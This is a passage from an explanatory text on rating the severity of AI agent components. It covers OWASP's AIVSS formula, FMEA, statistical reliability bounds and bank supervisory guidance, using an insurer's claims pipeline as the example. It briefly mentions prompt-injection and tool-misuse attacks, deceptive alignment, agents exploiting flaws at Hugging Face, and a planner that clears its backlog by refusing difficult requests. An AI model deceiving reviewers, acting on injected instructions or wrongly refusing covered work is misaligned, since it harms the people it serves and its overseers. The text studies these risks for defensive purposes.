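With B for the base score, F for the sum of the factors, T for the threat multiplier and M for the mitigation factor, the score is

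AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

The term 10 − B is the gap between the base score and the maximum, and the agent's factors fill part of it. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default, on the grounds that anyone can copy an attack written in plain language. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones that work consistently in real use. The default is 1.00.

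In the tool-misuse example, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent through its public interface, and the agent uses its code-writing tools to infect internal systems. Anyone on the internet can reach it without logging in, and the damage spreads beyond the agent, so the base score is 9.4. The calculation has four steps:

1. The room above the base score is 10 − 9.4 = 0.6.
2. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.5238.
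3. With no mitigation, the result is (9.4 + 0.5238) × 1.00 = 9.9238.
4. Rounded to one decimal place, the score is 9.9.

OWASP labels a score critical from 9.0, high from 7.0, medium from 4.0 and low below 4.0. These labels are unrelated to the insurer's severity categories, which also include "critical". Strong mitigation would reduce the example's score to 9.9238 × 0.67, or 6.6, which is medium.

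A single judgement about safeguards can lower a score substantially. Since no score can exceed 10, partial mitigation caps every flaw at 8.3 and strong mitigation caps it at 6.7. If a team persuades the assessor that its safeguards are "partial", none of its flaws can be rated critical. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation as provisional, open to revision when companies have reported how well their safeguards work.

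Another difficulty is that the same safeguard can be counted under two headings. Suppose the hidden-text flaw in the insurer's planner has an illustrative base score of 6.0. The uplift is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94, and the score is 7.9. The insurer then has an employee approve every action the planner takes. If the assessor treats this as a loss of autonomy, the factor sum falls to 4.0 and the score to 7.6. If the assessor treats it as strong mitigation, the score falls to 5.3. Counting it under both headings gives 5.1. An assessor should count the approval once and record under which heading. Calling it strong mitigation is hard to justify anyway, because the employee may not be able to see the hidden text.

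### When the agent outweighs the flaw

At the extremes, the formula can rank a nearly harmless flaw above a very serious one. A flaw with a base score of 0.1, the lowest above zero, scores 0.1 + 9.9 × 1.0 × 0.97, or 9.7, in an agent with all ten factors at their maximum. A flaw with a base score of 9.0 scores 9.0 in a system with none of the factors. Even a base score of zero, which in CVSS means that the flaw has no impact, would give 9.7 in the first agent.

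| Base score | Factor sum | Score without mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |

The last two rows show the more practical problem. In an agent like the one in the tool-misuse example, the most trivial flaw scores 8.7 and a devastating one scores 9.9. If that agent had forty flaws, the scores would do very little to help a security team decide which to fix first.

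OWASP acknowledges that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them, so the step from 5.0 to 6.0 need not equal the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It therefore advises assessors not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. A difference that crosses a severity boundary, such as 6.8 against 7.2, does count. The advice is sensible about decimals, but it makes the boundaries very important, because 7.0 is then equivalent to 8.9 but different from 6.9. It also leaves open why ordinal ratings should go into a formula that adds and multiplies them.

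When the base score is low but the final score is high, OWASP says that the agent is the main source of risk and that the right response is to restrict it. In its example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant. The base score is 2.1, the factor sum is 6.5 and the final score is 7.1. Reducing the base score to 1.0 would lower the final score only to 6.7. Removing the assistant's memory and its ability to modify itself would cut the factor sum to 4.5 and the final score to 5.5.

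This reply is persuasive for prompt injection. Nobody has a complete patch for it, so the flaw will still exist next year, and the insurer can reduce the risk more by removing permissions than by rewording the prompt. The reply is less persuasive for ordinary software flaws, which a team can often remove entirely, leaving nothing to score. A high AIVSS score on a minor flaw is best read as a warning about the agent, and the team should use the base scores to decide which flaws to fix first.

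Each score also applies to a particular scenario, although the examples have names that suggest whole categories. The example of changing an agent's goal has the lowest score of OWASP's ten because the assistant in it has no tools. In a December 2025 survey, OWASP's contributors ranked the same category among the most severe, just behind access control failures. The insurer's planner can pay and refuse claims, so the survey is a better guide to its situation than the example is.

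AIVSS also scores only flaws, and it treats a rogue agent as the result of other failures, such as failures in access control and traceability. For an incident like the one at Hugging Face, an assessor could score the software flaw the agents exploited but not their tendency to look for flaws. A planner that clears its backlog by refusing difficult requests might have no flaw in the CVSS sense.

The most important limit on severity ratings is that the base score records only harm to systems and data. In another of OWASP's examples, malware feeds false readings to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the supply. The base score is only medium, at 6.9, and the assessors recorded no effect on any system beyond the agent's own. The uplift raises the result to 9.2, but it is based on how the agent works and doesn't account for the city losing its water.

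At the insurer, a false payment and a false refusal of urgent treatment are both integrity failures, so a flaw that leads to either could receive the same score of 7.9. The insurer can use this score to compare security flaws, but it should also record the severity of the final decision, which is marginal for a single false payment and catastrophic for the refusal.

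## Rating a component whose failure modes are unknown

The fault injection test replayed mistakes the document reader had already made, and the insurer's threat model covered routes somebody had thought of. Raters also have to rate components that nobody has watched long enough to know how they fail, such as a newly bought language model or an old one after an update.

### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

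Engineers usually start with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a structured list of the ways in which each part of a system can go wrong. The US Armed Forces formalised it in 1949, according to Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*. The usual steps appear in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025). Engineers break the system down into functions, ask how each part could fail to perform its function, look for the causes, and trace the effects on the part and on the whole system. They then give each failure mode three scores, often from 1 to 10, and multiply them:

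risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Occurrence is how often the failure happens. Detection is how likely it is to go unnoticed, so a high detection score is bad. The failure modes whose scores have the highest product get attention first.

Two invented rows for the insurer show the weakness of the product.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
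| The planner refuses urgent treatment that the policy covers | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| The letter writer gets a customer's title wrong | 2 | 10 | 4 | 80 |

A possible death and a frequent nuisance get the same priority. If the insurer made wrong refusals slightly easier to notice, their detection score would fall to 3 and the product of their scores to 60, so the team would have to deal with the wrong titles first.

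Like OWASP's scores, these are only ranks, but multiplying them treats them as amounts. Suppose an occurrence score of 2 stands for one case in 10,000 and a score of 10 for one case in 10. Going from 2 to 10 makes the product five times as large, but the failure becomes 1,000 times as frequent. The radiotherapy report *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) describes its occurrence and detection scales as highly non-linear but keeps the multiplication for consistency and convenience. It uses the product to compare each failure mode with and without various quality checks. This is safer than ranking a death against a typing error, because each comparison concerns a single failure mode.

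### FMEA for models and agents

Recent papers on machine learning keep the list of failure modes but differ on how to score them. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies FMEA to the process that produces a model, in eleven steps from requesting data to analysing feedback. One failure mode it lists is late data collection, which can leave a model trained on the wrong season. At the insurer, the equivalent would be a fraud scorer trained before hospitals changed their invoices. The paper keeps the multiplied score.

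*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) includes a table that lists the typical causes of each failure mode, the signals that reveal it and the controls that limit it. The table also places each mode on one or more of four levels: a technical component, the agent's working loop, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents with its governance. For stale or poisoned memory, for example, the signals include unsupported claims that keep coming back, and the controls include filtering what enters the memory. The table leaves out how often each failure happens, so a team can use it without knowing that frequency.

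*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses the example of deceptive alignment, in which training rewards a model for outputs that trick human reviewers. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but non-zero and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the resulting score is extreme. But the score depends heavily on the guessed occurrence. With illustrative scores of 10, 2 and 10, the product is only 200 out of a possible 1,000, less than the 210 for a moderate, fairly common problem scored 6, 7 and 5. The conclusion that deceptive alignment deserves attention is sensible because of its severity, but the product doesn't support it.

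Published lists can't supply the severity either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of each of its example failures, but describes these ratings as illustrative judgements for a typical high-stakes setting, with no empirical validation. The ratings also depend on the agent's autonomy and on whether anyone would detect the failure before it did harm, which the insurer records separately.

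*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses FMEA on a running system to decide which alarms a person should read. It adapts the four severity categories of the US military standard. In the test, an early-stage agent system processed financial audit documents for 120 fictional companies. It ran once on a clean set of documents for each company and again, for 100 of them, on a set with one planted error, for a total of 220 runs. The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The triage software sent the 243 critical findings to people and left the 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking, which reduced the number people had to read by a factor of 43.

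Of the 243 findings, 220 came from a fault in the test set-up, which counted hidden files as documents, so every run appeared to have lost half its material. The alarms also looked the same whether or not a run contained a planted error. The system treated every document as an invoice, and the stage that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. These larger defects hid the planted errors. Boston and colleagues chose an immature system on purpose, and they reasonably conclude that a team should repair such defects before it tries to detect individual errors.

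The software routed findings by severity alone, because a test on one artificial system couldn't supply the probability and exposure that the full method also uses. This supports starting from severity when likelihood is unknown. But people had set each monitor's suggested severity in advance, so such a system neither rates nor reports a failure that no monitor looks for.

### Why the list stays incomplete

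Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a list of agent failure modes in April 2025. About a year later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories. The team had not anticipated some of the failures that led to the update. One new category covers material that enters early in a session and biases the agent's later steps, although no single step looks wrong.

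Collecting real failures helps only with failures that people notice. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) builds its categories from 385 faults selected from 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes in 40 software projects. Someone had to notice each fault before it could enter the collection, so a fault that makes a reader silently turn one diagnosis code into another would probably be missing.

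Younus and colleagues report that FMEA becomes speculative for technology with no failure history, and that it often misses unexpected interactions between components. Both problems apply to agents, which also behave less predictably than rule-based software, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes. An unknown failure mode can't be listed in an FMEA table, so it doesn't affect the priorities. Raters therefore need methods that don't require listing failure modes in advance.

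### Rating by the interface

Raters who don't know how a component fails may still know what outputs it can send to the rest of the pipeline. They can assume that any of these outputs may occur at the worst moment, and ask what would happen then. The threat model includes the same assumption for outputs that an attacker chooses, but here it applies without an attacker.

Suppose the insurer adds a second reader that only sorts the incoming mail. It gives each document one of three labels, "invoice", "treatment request" or "other", and ordinary software puts the document in the matching queue. There are two wrong labels for each kind of document, so the sorter can make six different errors. The original reader writes free text. If it can write 200 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, it has about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible outputs.

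Safety engineers use short lists of guide words to make sure they consider the ways an output can fail besides having wrong content.

| Guide word | Reader with three labels | Reader with free text |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | A document gets no label and joins no queue | The transcript lacks a page, or only the word "unstable" |
| Unrequested | A document gets a second label and joins two queues | The transcript contains a sentence that is not in the letter |
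| Early | The label comes before the scanner has delivered the last page | The planner receives a transcript before the hospital's correction arrives |
| Late | A request from Friday gets its label on Monday | The transcript arrives after the planner has refused |
| Wrong value | One of six mix-ups, such as a treatment request in the invoice queue | Any false statement |

These words resemble the four kinds of unsafe action in STPA. The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* uses a language model to write the content, but software goes through all four kinds for every control action, so coverage doesn't depend on the model recalling them. Raters can do the same with a grid that has a row for each output and requires every cell to be filled. This keeps them from skipping a question, although they can still answer it badly.

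Both readers are catastrophic on this first pass, because a patient can die if an urgent request waits in the invoice queue over a weekend. Limiting a component to three labels makes the list of its failures short enough for engineers to deal with every item, though the worst label can still cause harm. Suppose all treatment requests arrive through a portal for hospitals. Ordinary software could put everything from that portal in the treatment queue, whatever the label. A missing, late or wrong label then couldn't affect a treatment request, and the mail sorter would inherit its severity from payments alone, which would make it critical.

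Engineers can't work through 10⁹⁴⁰ outputs in this way. They have to assume the free-text reader may produce whichever sentence would do the most harm, such as a plausible statement that the patient's condition is mild. The reader's rating stays catastrophic until something outside it restricts what it can output or what the planner can do with that output.

Something outside the model has to enforce the three labels, as with any limit on the map. Raters should also include all of the component's other outputs, such as confidence scores and error messages. In the case Wu described, the harmful output was an error message that ended up among a user's notes.

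This method gives a reader component that has run for five years without a recorded failure the same severity as one installed yesterday. The clean record is evidence only about the component's influence and the checks on it, and a larger record can support stronger conclusions about them.

### Putting a limit on failures nobody has seen

Suppose a component has come through n trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

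(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 200 clean trials, dividing 3 by 200 gives the 1.5% mentioned earlier. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000, the insurer would need 30,000 clean trials. Collecting that many real refusals at 10 a day would take 3,000 working days, or about twelve years, and somebody would have to know the right decision in each case. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

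*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes zero-failure tests as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering. It also considers developers who have calibrated their system to pass. This is a concern for classifiers because one that marked every message as urgent would pass a test that counted only missed urgent messages.

The insurer can also estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If 12 of its 400 logged failures are the only example of their kind, that chance is about 12/400, or 3%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It works by treating each logged failure in turn as if it were the next one and comparing it with the other 399. Exactly 12 of the 400 would be of a new kind.

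The insurer should therefore expect about 3 of its next 100 failures to be of a kind missing from its log. This estimate depends on how finely the team divides failures into kinds. A team that labels every failure "wrong text" will have no singletons and will conclude that it has seen every kind. The estimate also doesn't predict how severe the new kinds will be. Pan and colleagues point out that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so 400 mild failures are weak evidence that the next new kind will be mild.

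Both calculations assume that:

- the trials are independent
- future cases come from the same mixture as past ones
- somebody recognises every failure.

Pipelines can easily break all three assumptions. Suppose the 30,000 clean trials cover only 60 invoice layouts, and the reader gets a given layout either always right or always wrong. Repeating each layout 500 times adds no information, so the insurer effectively has 60 trials. The bound is then 3/60, or 5% of layouts, instead of 0.01% of invoices.

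If a hospital group introduces a new layout, the old trials may not apply to it. The same goes for a change inside the pipeline, and Pan and colleagues advise teams to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes. If a supplier updates its model every three months, the insurer cannot collect twelve years of trials on any one version.

### Starting from a belief that people can defend

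Bayesian inference can reduce the number of trials needed by using what people knew before testing. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new component. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the parts of the prior that assessors can defend, and takes the most pessimistic result across all priors that fit those parts.

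Let X be the unknown failure probability, k the number of successes so far, r the number of failures and m the number of future cases. The chance that all m future cases succeed is

E[Xʳ(1 − X)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / E[Xʳ(1 − X)ᵏ]

E stands for the average over the prior. The method looks for the prior that makes this fraction as small as possible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that assessors are 90% sure that a fixed payment rule never fails in a certain way, and have no view on how to spread the remaining 10% over possible failure rates. The rule then passes 3,000 tests. Of the priors that fit the assessors' belief, the one that gives the highest chance of failure in the next case puts the whole 10% on a failure rate of about 1 in 2,900. The tests would have exposed a much higher rate, and a much lower one would add little risk. Under this prior, the chance of failure in the next case is about 1 in 76,000.

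The low figure depends on the assessors' starting confidence of 90%. If they had started with no belief, the worst prior would be that the rule nearly always fails and has so far been very lucky, and 3,000 successes would prove nothing. People can become confident that a fixed rule is free of a certain fault by reading it line by line, but it is hard to see how they could defend 90% for a language model.

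Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how much evidence a cautious assessment requires. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that the next m cases all succeed after k successes and no failures is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1). After 4,602 such successes, the chance that the next 46 cases all succeed is 4,603/4,649, or 99%.

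The conservative calculation keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. To reach the same 99%, the software now needs 46,861 successes, about ten times as many. If one failure occurs, the required total is 9,229 cases under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the conservative one. Both calculations give the three ranges the same probabilities, so the difference comes entirely from details that the uniform prior adds without evidence.

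Many teams retrain a model after a failure and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite Littlewood and Wright, who found it more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. This caution is easy to justify for a learned component, because retraining can introduce new errors as well as remove old ones.

These calculations still treat the tests as independent. According to Salako and Muhammad, small departures from this assumption can have a significant effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds for assessors who suspect that their tests are correlated, but they must also state how confident they are about the correlation.

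### Forecasting rare behaviour

A language model can give a harmful answer to one request in a thousand, and it can also give one harmful answer in a thousand to the same request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this second kind of variation to predict failures that a small test doesn't contain. The method has four steps:

1. For each query in a test set, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, for example by sampling many answers.
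2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest p to expect among many more queries.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological instructions to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across their tests of the riskiest query in this area, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the extreme ones.

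The insurer could run each of 1,000 past requests 100 times through a copy of its pipeline. This might show that the planner refuses a covered request in 2 of 100 runs, a problem that a single run would probably miss. The insurer could then estimate how badly the planner would handle the worst of 100,000 requests.

A tenfold error is large for a decision that could kill somebody. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the original test, and they didn't study the effect of changes in the queries. The most important limit for the insurer is that testers must name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method can find rare examples of wrong refusals but not a kind of failure that nobody has thought to look for.

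### Accepting some runs and stopping others

Conformal risk control takes a different approach. It leaves the component as it is and sets a threshold for when to trust it, in a way that limits the average rate of accepted failures. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, adapt it to agents. They start with n complete past runs that somebody has audited. Each run has a risk score, and the system accepts a run if its score is at most λ. The loss L of a run is 1 if the system accepts it and it contains a failure, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is the largest λ for which

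(1 + sum of the n losses) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the rate of accepted failures the company will tolerate. With 999 audited runs and α = 2%, the system may accept at most 19 failed runs, because (1 + 19)/1,000 is 2%. The added 1 makes the rule slightly cautious. It also means a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 audited runs, even if no accepted run failed.

The guarantee covers the share of all runs that are both accepted and wrong. If the system accepted only one run in ten, a limit of 2% would allow a fifth of the accepted runs to be failures. The insurer should therefore also report the failure rate among accepted runs.

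Opoku and Banahene also prove that a check on the final answer can miss failures further upstream. Let A be 1 if the system accepts an answer, V be 1 if the answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed, for example because a tool returned a wrong result. A run counts as failed if either V or U is 1, so its failure indicator is V + (1 − V)U. Multiplying by A and taking averages gives

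E[A × failure] = E[A × V] + E[A × (1 − V) × U]

A check on the final answer controls only the rate of visible errors. Suppose the insurer accepts 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are visibly wrong and another 40 look fine but are based on a misread letter. The check would measure an error rate of 1%, but the true rate is 5%.

The proof is little more than arithmetic, and it doesn't show how large the hidden term is in practice. Some of the 40 misread letters may have led to the right decision anyway. But for the insurer, the hidden term includes the case that matters most, a refusal that applies the policy correctly to the wrong diagnosis. Nobody can tell that such a refusal is wrong without looking at the reader's work. Opoku and Banahene therefore score every step and combine the scores into one for the whole run.

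The guarantee requires past and future runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. When inputs drift, the method gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current one and calculates an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each run. If only 20 of 1,000 past runs resemble a new invoice layout and share nearly all the weight, the effective sample size is about 20, and the insurer should treat the threshold as fragile. A failure also counts as a loss only if auditors recognise it, so an unfamiliar kind of failure may be counted as a success.

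### Stating the ignorance

Sometimes raters don't know which decisions a component affects. Suppose the insurer buys a model that summarises phone calls, and several teams start using the summaries before anyone updates the map. A rater who has to choose one severity category will either guess or leave the field blank, and neither shows how much is unknown.

Belief functions, a method that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, let raters assign weight to a group of categories without dividing it among them. The weights, called masses, add up to 1. For the call summariser, with invented numbers and the ratings for single decisions, they could be:

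- 0.5 on marginal, for evidence that the summaries affect only small payments
- 0.3 on marginal or critical, for a log that shows payments but not their size
- 0.2 on any of the four categories, because some teams haven't yet answered.

The belief in a statement is the total mass on groups that lie entirely within it. Its plausibility is the total mass on groups that overlap it. No group lies entirely within "critical or worse", so the belief in that statement is 0. The second and third groups overlap it, so its plausibility is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

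| Statement | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal or worse | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Critical or worse | 0 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 0.2 |

If the raters instead calculated a single probability by dividing each mass equally among its categories, "critical or worse" would get 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. A manager who saw only that figure couldn't tell whether it came from evidence of serious harm or from unanswered emails. The pair of 0 and 0.5 shows that no evidence yet points specifically to critical harm and that none rules it out.

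A cautious rule is to assign the worst category with a plausibility above zero until evidence lowers the rating. The call summariser starts as catastrophic. If the insurer then changes the permissions so that no summary can be used in a decision about treatment, the mass of 0.2 covers only negligible, marginal and critical. The plausibility of catastrophic falls to 0, and the rating drops to critical. It drops again to marginal when a better log shows that all the payments are small and the remaining teams confirm that they use the summaries for nothing else.

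Raters choose the exact masses by judgement, but the rating doesn't depend on them. Whether the third mass is 0.2 or 0.05, the summariser is still rated catastrophic until somebody closes the route by which it can affect treatment. Ignoring plausibilities below some threshold would bring back the guess about likelihood that raters were trying to avoid.

The map prevents the worst over-rating under this rule, because not knowing how a component fails doesn't add to the decisions it can reach. The insurer's letter writer is still rated negligible, even though nobody knows all the ways it can fail. This partly answers engineers who will object that the rule over-rates everything, since there is always something nobody has checked.

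Salako and Muhammad respond to a similar complaint, that their own method is too conservative. If assessors divide the possible failure rates into only two ranges, a single observed failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many successes there were. Salako and Muhammad argue that the complaint is misguided, because this result reflects how little the assessors were able to claim. Assessors can avoid it by providing evidence strong enough to rule out the bad case. For a severity rating, that evidence is often easy to get. Looking up a permission takes minutes, and replacing free text with three labels can shorten the list of possible failures without anyone learning more about the model.

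The complaint still applies where many components feed one planner, because most of them will keep the top rating. The insurer can waste less testing by starting with the components that would lose that rating on a single fact, such as a missing permission, and then measuring the influence of the rest.

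## Setting requirements and revising the rating

A component that keeps a high rating needs more safety work. In the US military standard, the criticality index determines the level of rigour, which is how thoroughly a team must analyse and test the software. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018), a guide for defence programmes and their contractors, lists the detailed tasks for each level. Each level adds tasks to those required at the levels below it, and the table shows a selection.

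| Index | Tasks added at this level |
|---|---|
| Any | Analyse the hazards, check code against coding standards, review every proposed change for safety |
| 4 | Trace safety requirements to hazards and to the design, run tests on each unit of code |
| 3 | Trace code to safety requirements, run every statement of the code at least once in testing |
| 2 | Separate high-rigour functions from the rest, test abnormal inputs and failures, test the outcomes of conditions and decisions |
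| 1 | Walk through safety-critical code in detail, look for unused code, show that each condition can change a decision by itself |

The last task at index 1 is modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the insurer's payment service releases money only if the amount is at most 5,000 euros and the payee's account is registered. Testers need three cases: one where both conditions hold, one where only the amount is too high, and one where only the account is unregistered. If the service pays in the first case and refuses in the other two, the tests have shown that each condition can change the result by itself.

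### What carries over to a trained model

The payment service is ordinary software, so its developers can complete all these tasks. The document reader, however, uses a language model, which performs nearly the same arithmetic on every input. A single invoice would run almost every statement in the model's program, so testers could report nearly full statement coverage without learning how the reader handles the next invoice.

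Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, agree that code coverage doesn't apply to language-model agents, whose behaviour depends on countless combinations of inputs, tool calls and environments. They suggest measuring coverage by kinds of behaviour, capabilities or listed failure modes, but leave defining such a measure to later research. One weakness of measuring coverage by listed failure modes is that the list is incomplete.

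It is also hard to trace a requirement to a specific part of a learned model. For example, the reader is required to tell the diagnosis code I20.0 from I20.9. In a conventional program, an engineer could point to the lines that compare the two codes, but in the reader this ability is spread across millions or billions of numbers. The insurer can trace the requirement to training examples that contain both codes and to a test set of blurred scans. This shows that somebody tested the requirement, but not which part of the model meets it or what else that part does.

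Reviewers can read a model's prompt, the software around it and a sample of its training data, but they can't read its weights as they would read code.

| Military task | Closest substitute for a learned component | What the substitute can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Trace code to requirements | Trace each requirement to training data and test results | Where in the model the behaviour comes from |
| Walk through the code | Review the prompt, the training data and the surrounding software | That the model contains no unwanted behaviour |
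| Cover every statement and condition | Cover each kind of document, failure mode and final decision | How the model handles a kind that nobody listed |
| Pass or fail each test | Run each test many times and require a minimum success rate | That the next run will succeed |

Programmes may adapt the military list, but the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities recommend changing only the level at which a task starts to apply. They treat rewording a task as a last resort, and the customer must approve any change and the reasons for it. Every substitute in the table is a rewording. If the insurer adopts the substitutes, somebody outside the development team should approve each one, and the record should name the original task. Otherwise someone reading the record later may assume that a component at index 1 had its code analysed. The insurer should also record a High risk for its reader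 and its planner, as the military standard requires for unfinished top-level work.

At index 2 and above, designers must keep high-rigour functions separate from the rest. This demanding task carries over well to agent pipelines, and the insurer did it when it split the planner in two.

### Requirements for the insurer's components

The table below gives illustrative requirements for the insurer's pipeline after the split. No component has an index of 3.

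| Index | Components | Tests | Permissions | Review | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Document reader, clause retriever, refusals planner, payments planner | Fault injection on the worst group of cases, attempts to break the pipeline, repeated runs | Only the tools each one needs, with payment caps in ordinary software | A person signs each refusal, and an outsider to the team approves each change | Daily comparison of sampled decisions with the original documents |
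| 2 | Fraud scorer | Extreme scores on genuine claims, fraudulent claims that look honest | No tools, and a number as its only output | An outsider to the team approves each change | Weekly comparison of scores across hospitals and invoice layouts |
| 4 | Letter writer | Check of deadlines and coverage statements | Can write only the text of a letter | None before sending | Monthly search of complaints |

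The refusals planner moves to index 2 once the nurse has passed her test. The index is lower because of her signature, so the insurer can't use the lower index as a reason to stop requiring it. The insurer can cut back on other work, such as detailed review of the planner's prompts, as long as her review continues.

### What US bank supervisors ask for

US bank supervisors' April 2026 guidance on model risk calls for more work on models that are more material, but doesn't prescribe a list of tasks. It doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. The guidance has several numbers, including Bulletin 2026-13 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve.

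OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is guidance meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. It excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a payment limit like the insurer's would not count as a model. According to the software vendor Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a footnote adds that a bank's own risk management should guide the controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

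The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request was still planned in July 2026, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and does not seem to have appeared by early December. A separate request from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, mentions agents but is about examinations of banks' IT.

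The OCC has since addressed agents on its own, in a November 2026 framework for examiners on what it calls "super intelligence", a term that covers generative and agentic AI. The framework has a section on assessing how critical a use is, and it gives illustrative risk tiers for agents (OCC, 2026). According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), it has 16 components, which create no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes oversight that becomes stricter as the possible consequences worsen.

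Mayer Brown adds that the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, while the new framework is more applicable to those that are. If a bank ran a pipeline like the insurer's, the fraud scorer could fall under the April guidance and the planner under the new framework. The bank would have to connect the two itself, because a team working from only one document could easily miss that the scorer's severity comes from what the planner does with its score.

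The three US supervisory agencies have been asking banks how they limit their agents, who approves the agents' actions and how staff can shut them down, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (October 2026).

### A score for each agent

Narayanan and Nagaraj, whose *Recursive Governance* supplied the method for unrolling loops, propose a more exact scheme for financial institutions. They score each agent on three attributes:

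- **Impact (I)**, from 1 to 10, is the greatest harm that a wrong output could do. The owner of the business line sets it, and the chief risk officer or a delegate signs it.
- **Autonomy (A)**, from 1 to 5, runs from human approval of every action to no review of individual actions.
- **Tool access (T)** adds up points for each tool: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading external data, 2.5 for a change that somebody can reverse and 5 for one that nobody can. The total stops at 20.

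The score is

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

The maximum score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. An agent is in Tier 1, the strictest, if it scores at least 28.5, in Tier 2 if it scores at least 15.2 but less than 28.5, and in Tier 3 if it scores less than 15.2. Their trade execution agent has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and 13 tool points, so it scores 0.6 × 10 × 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2 and is in Tier 1.

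The cap on tool points keeps a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One agent in the inventory has 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Without the cap and the weights, its score would be the product of impact and autonomy plus 30 tool points, for a total of 32, which would put it near the top. With them, it scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3.

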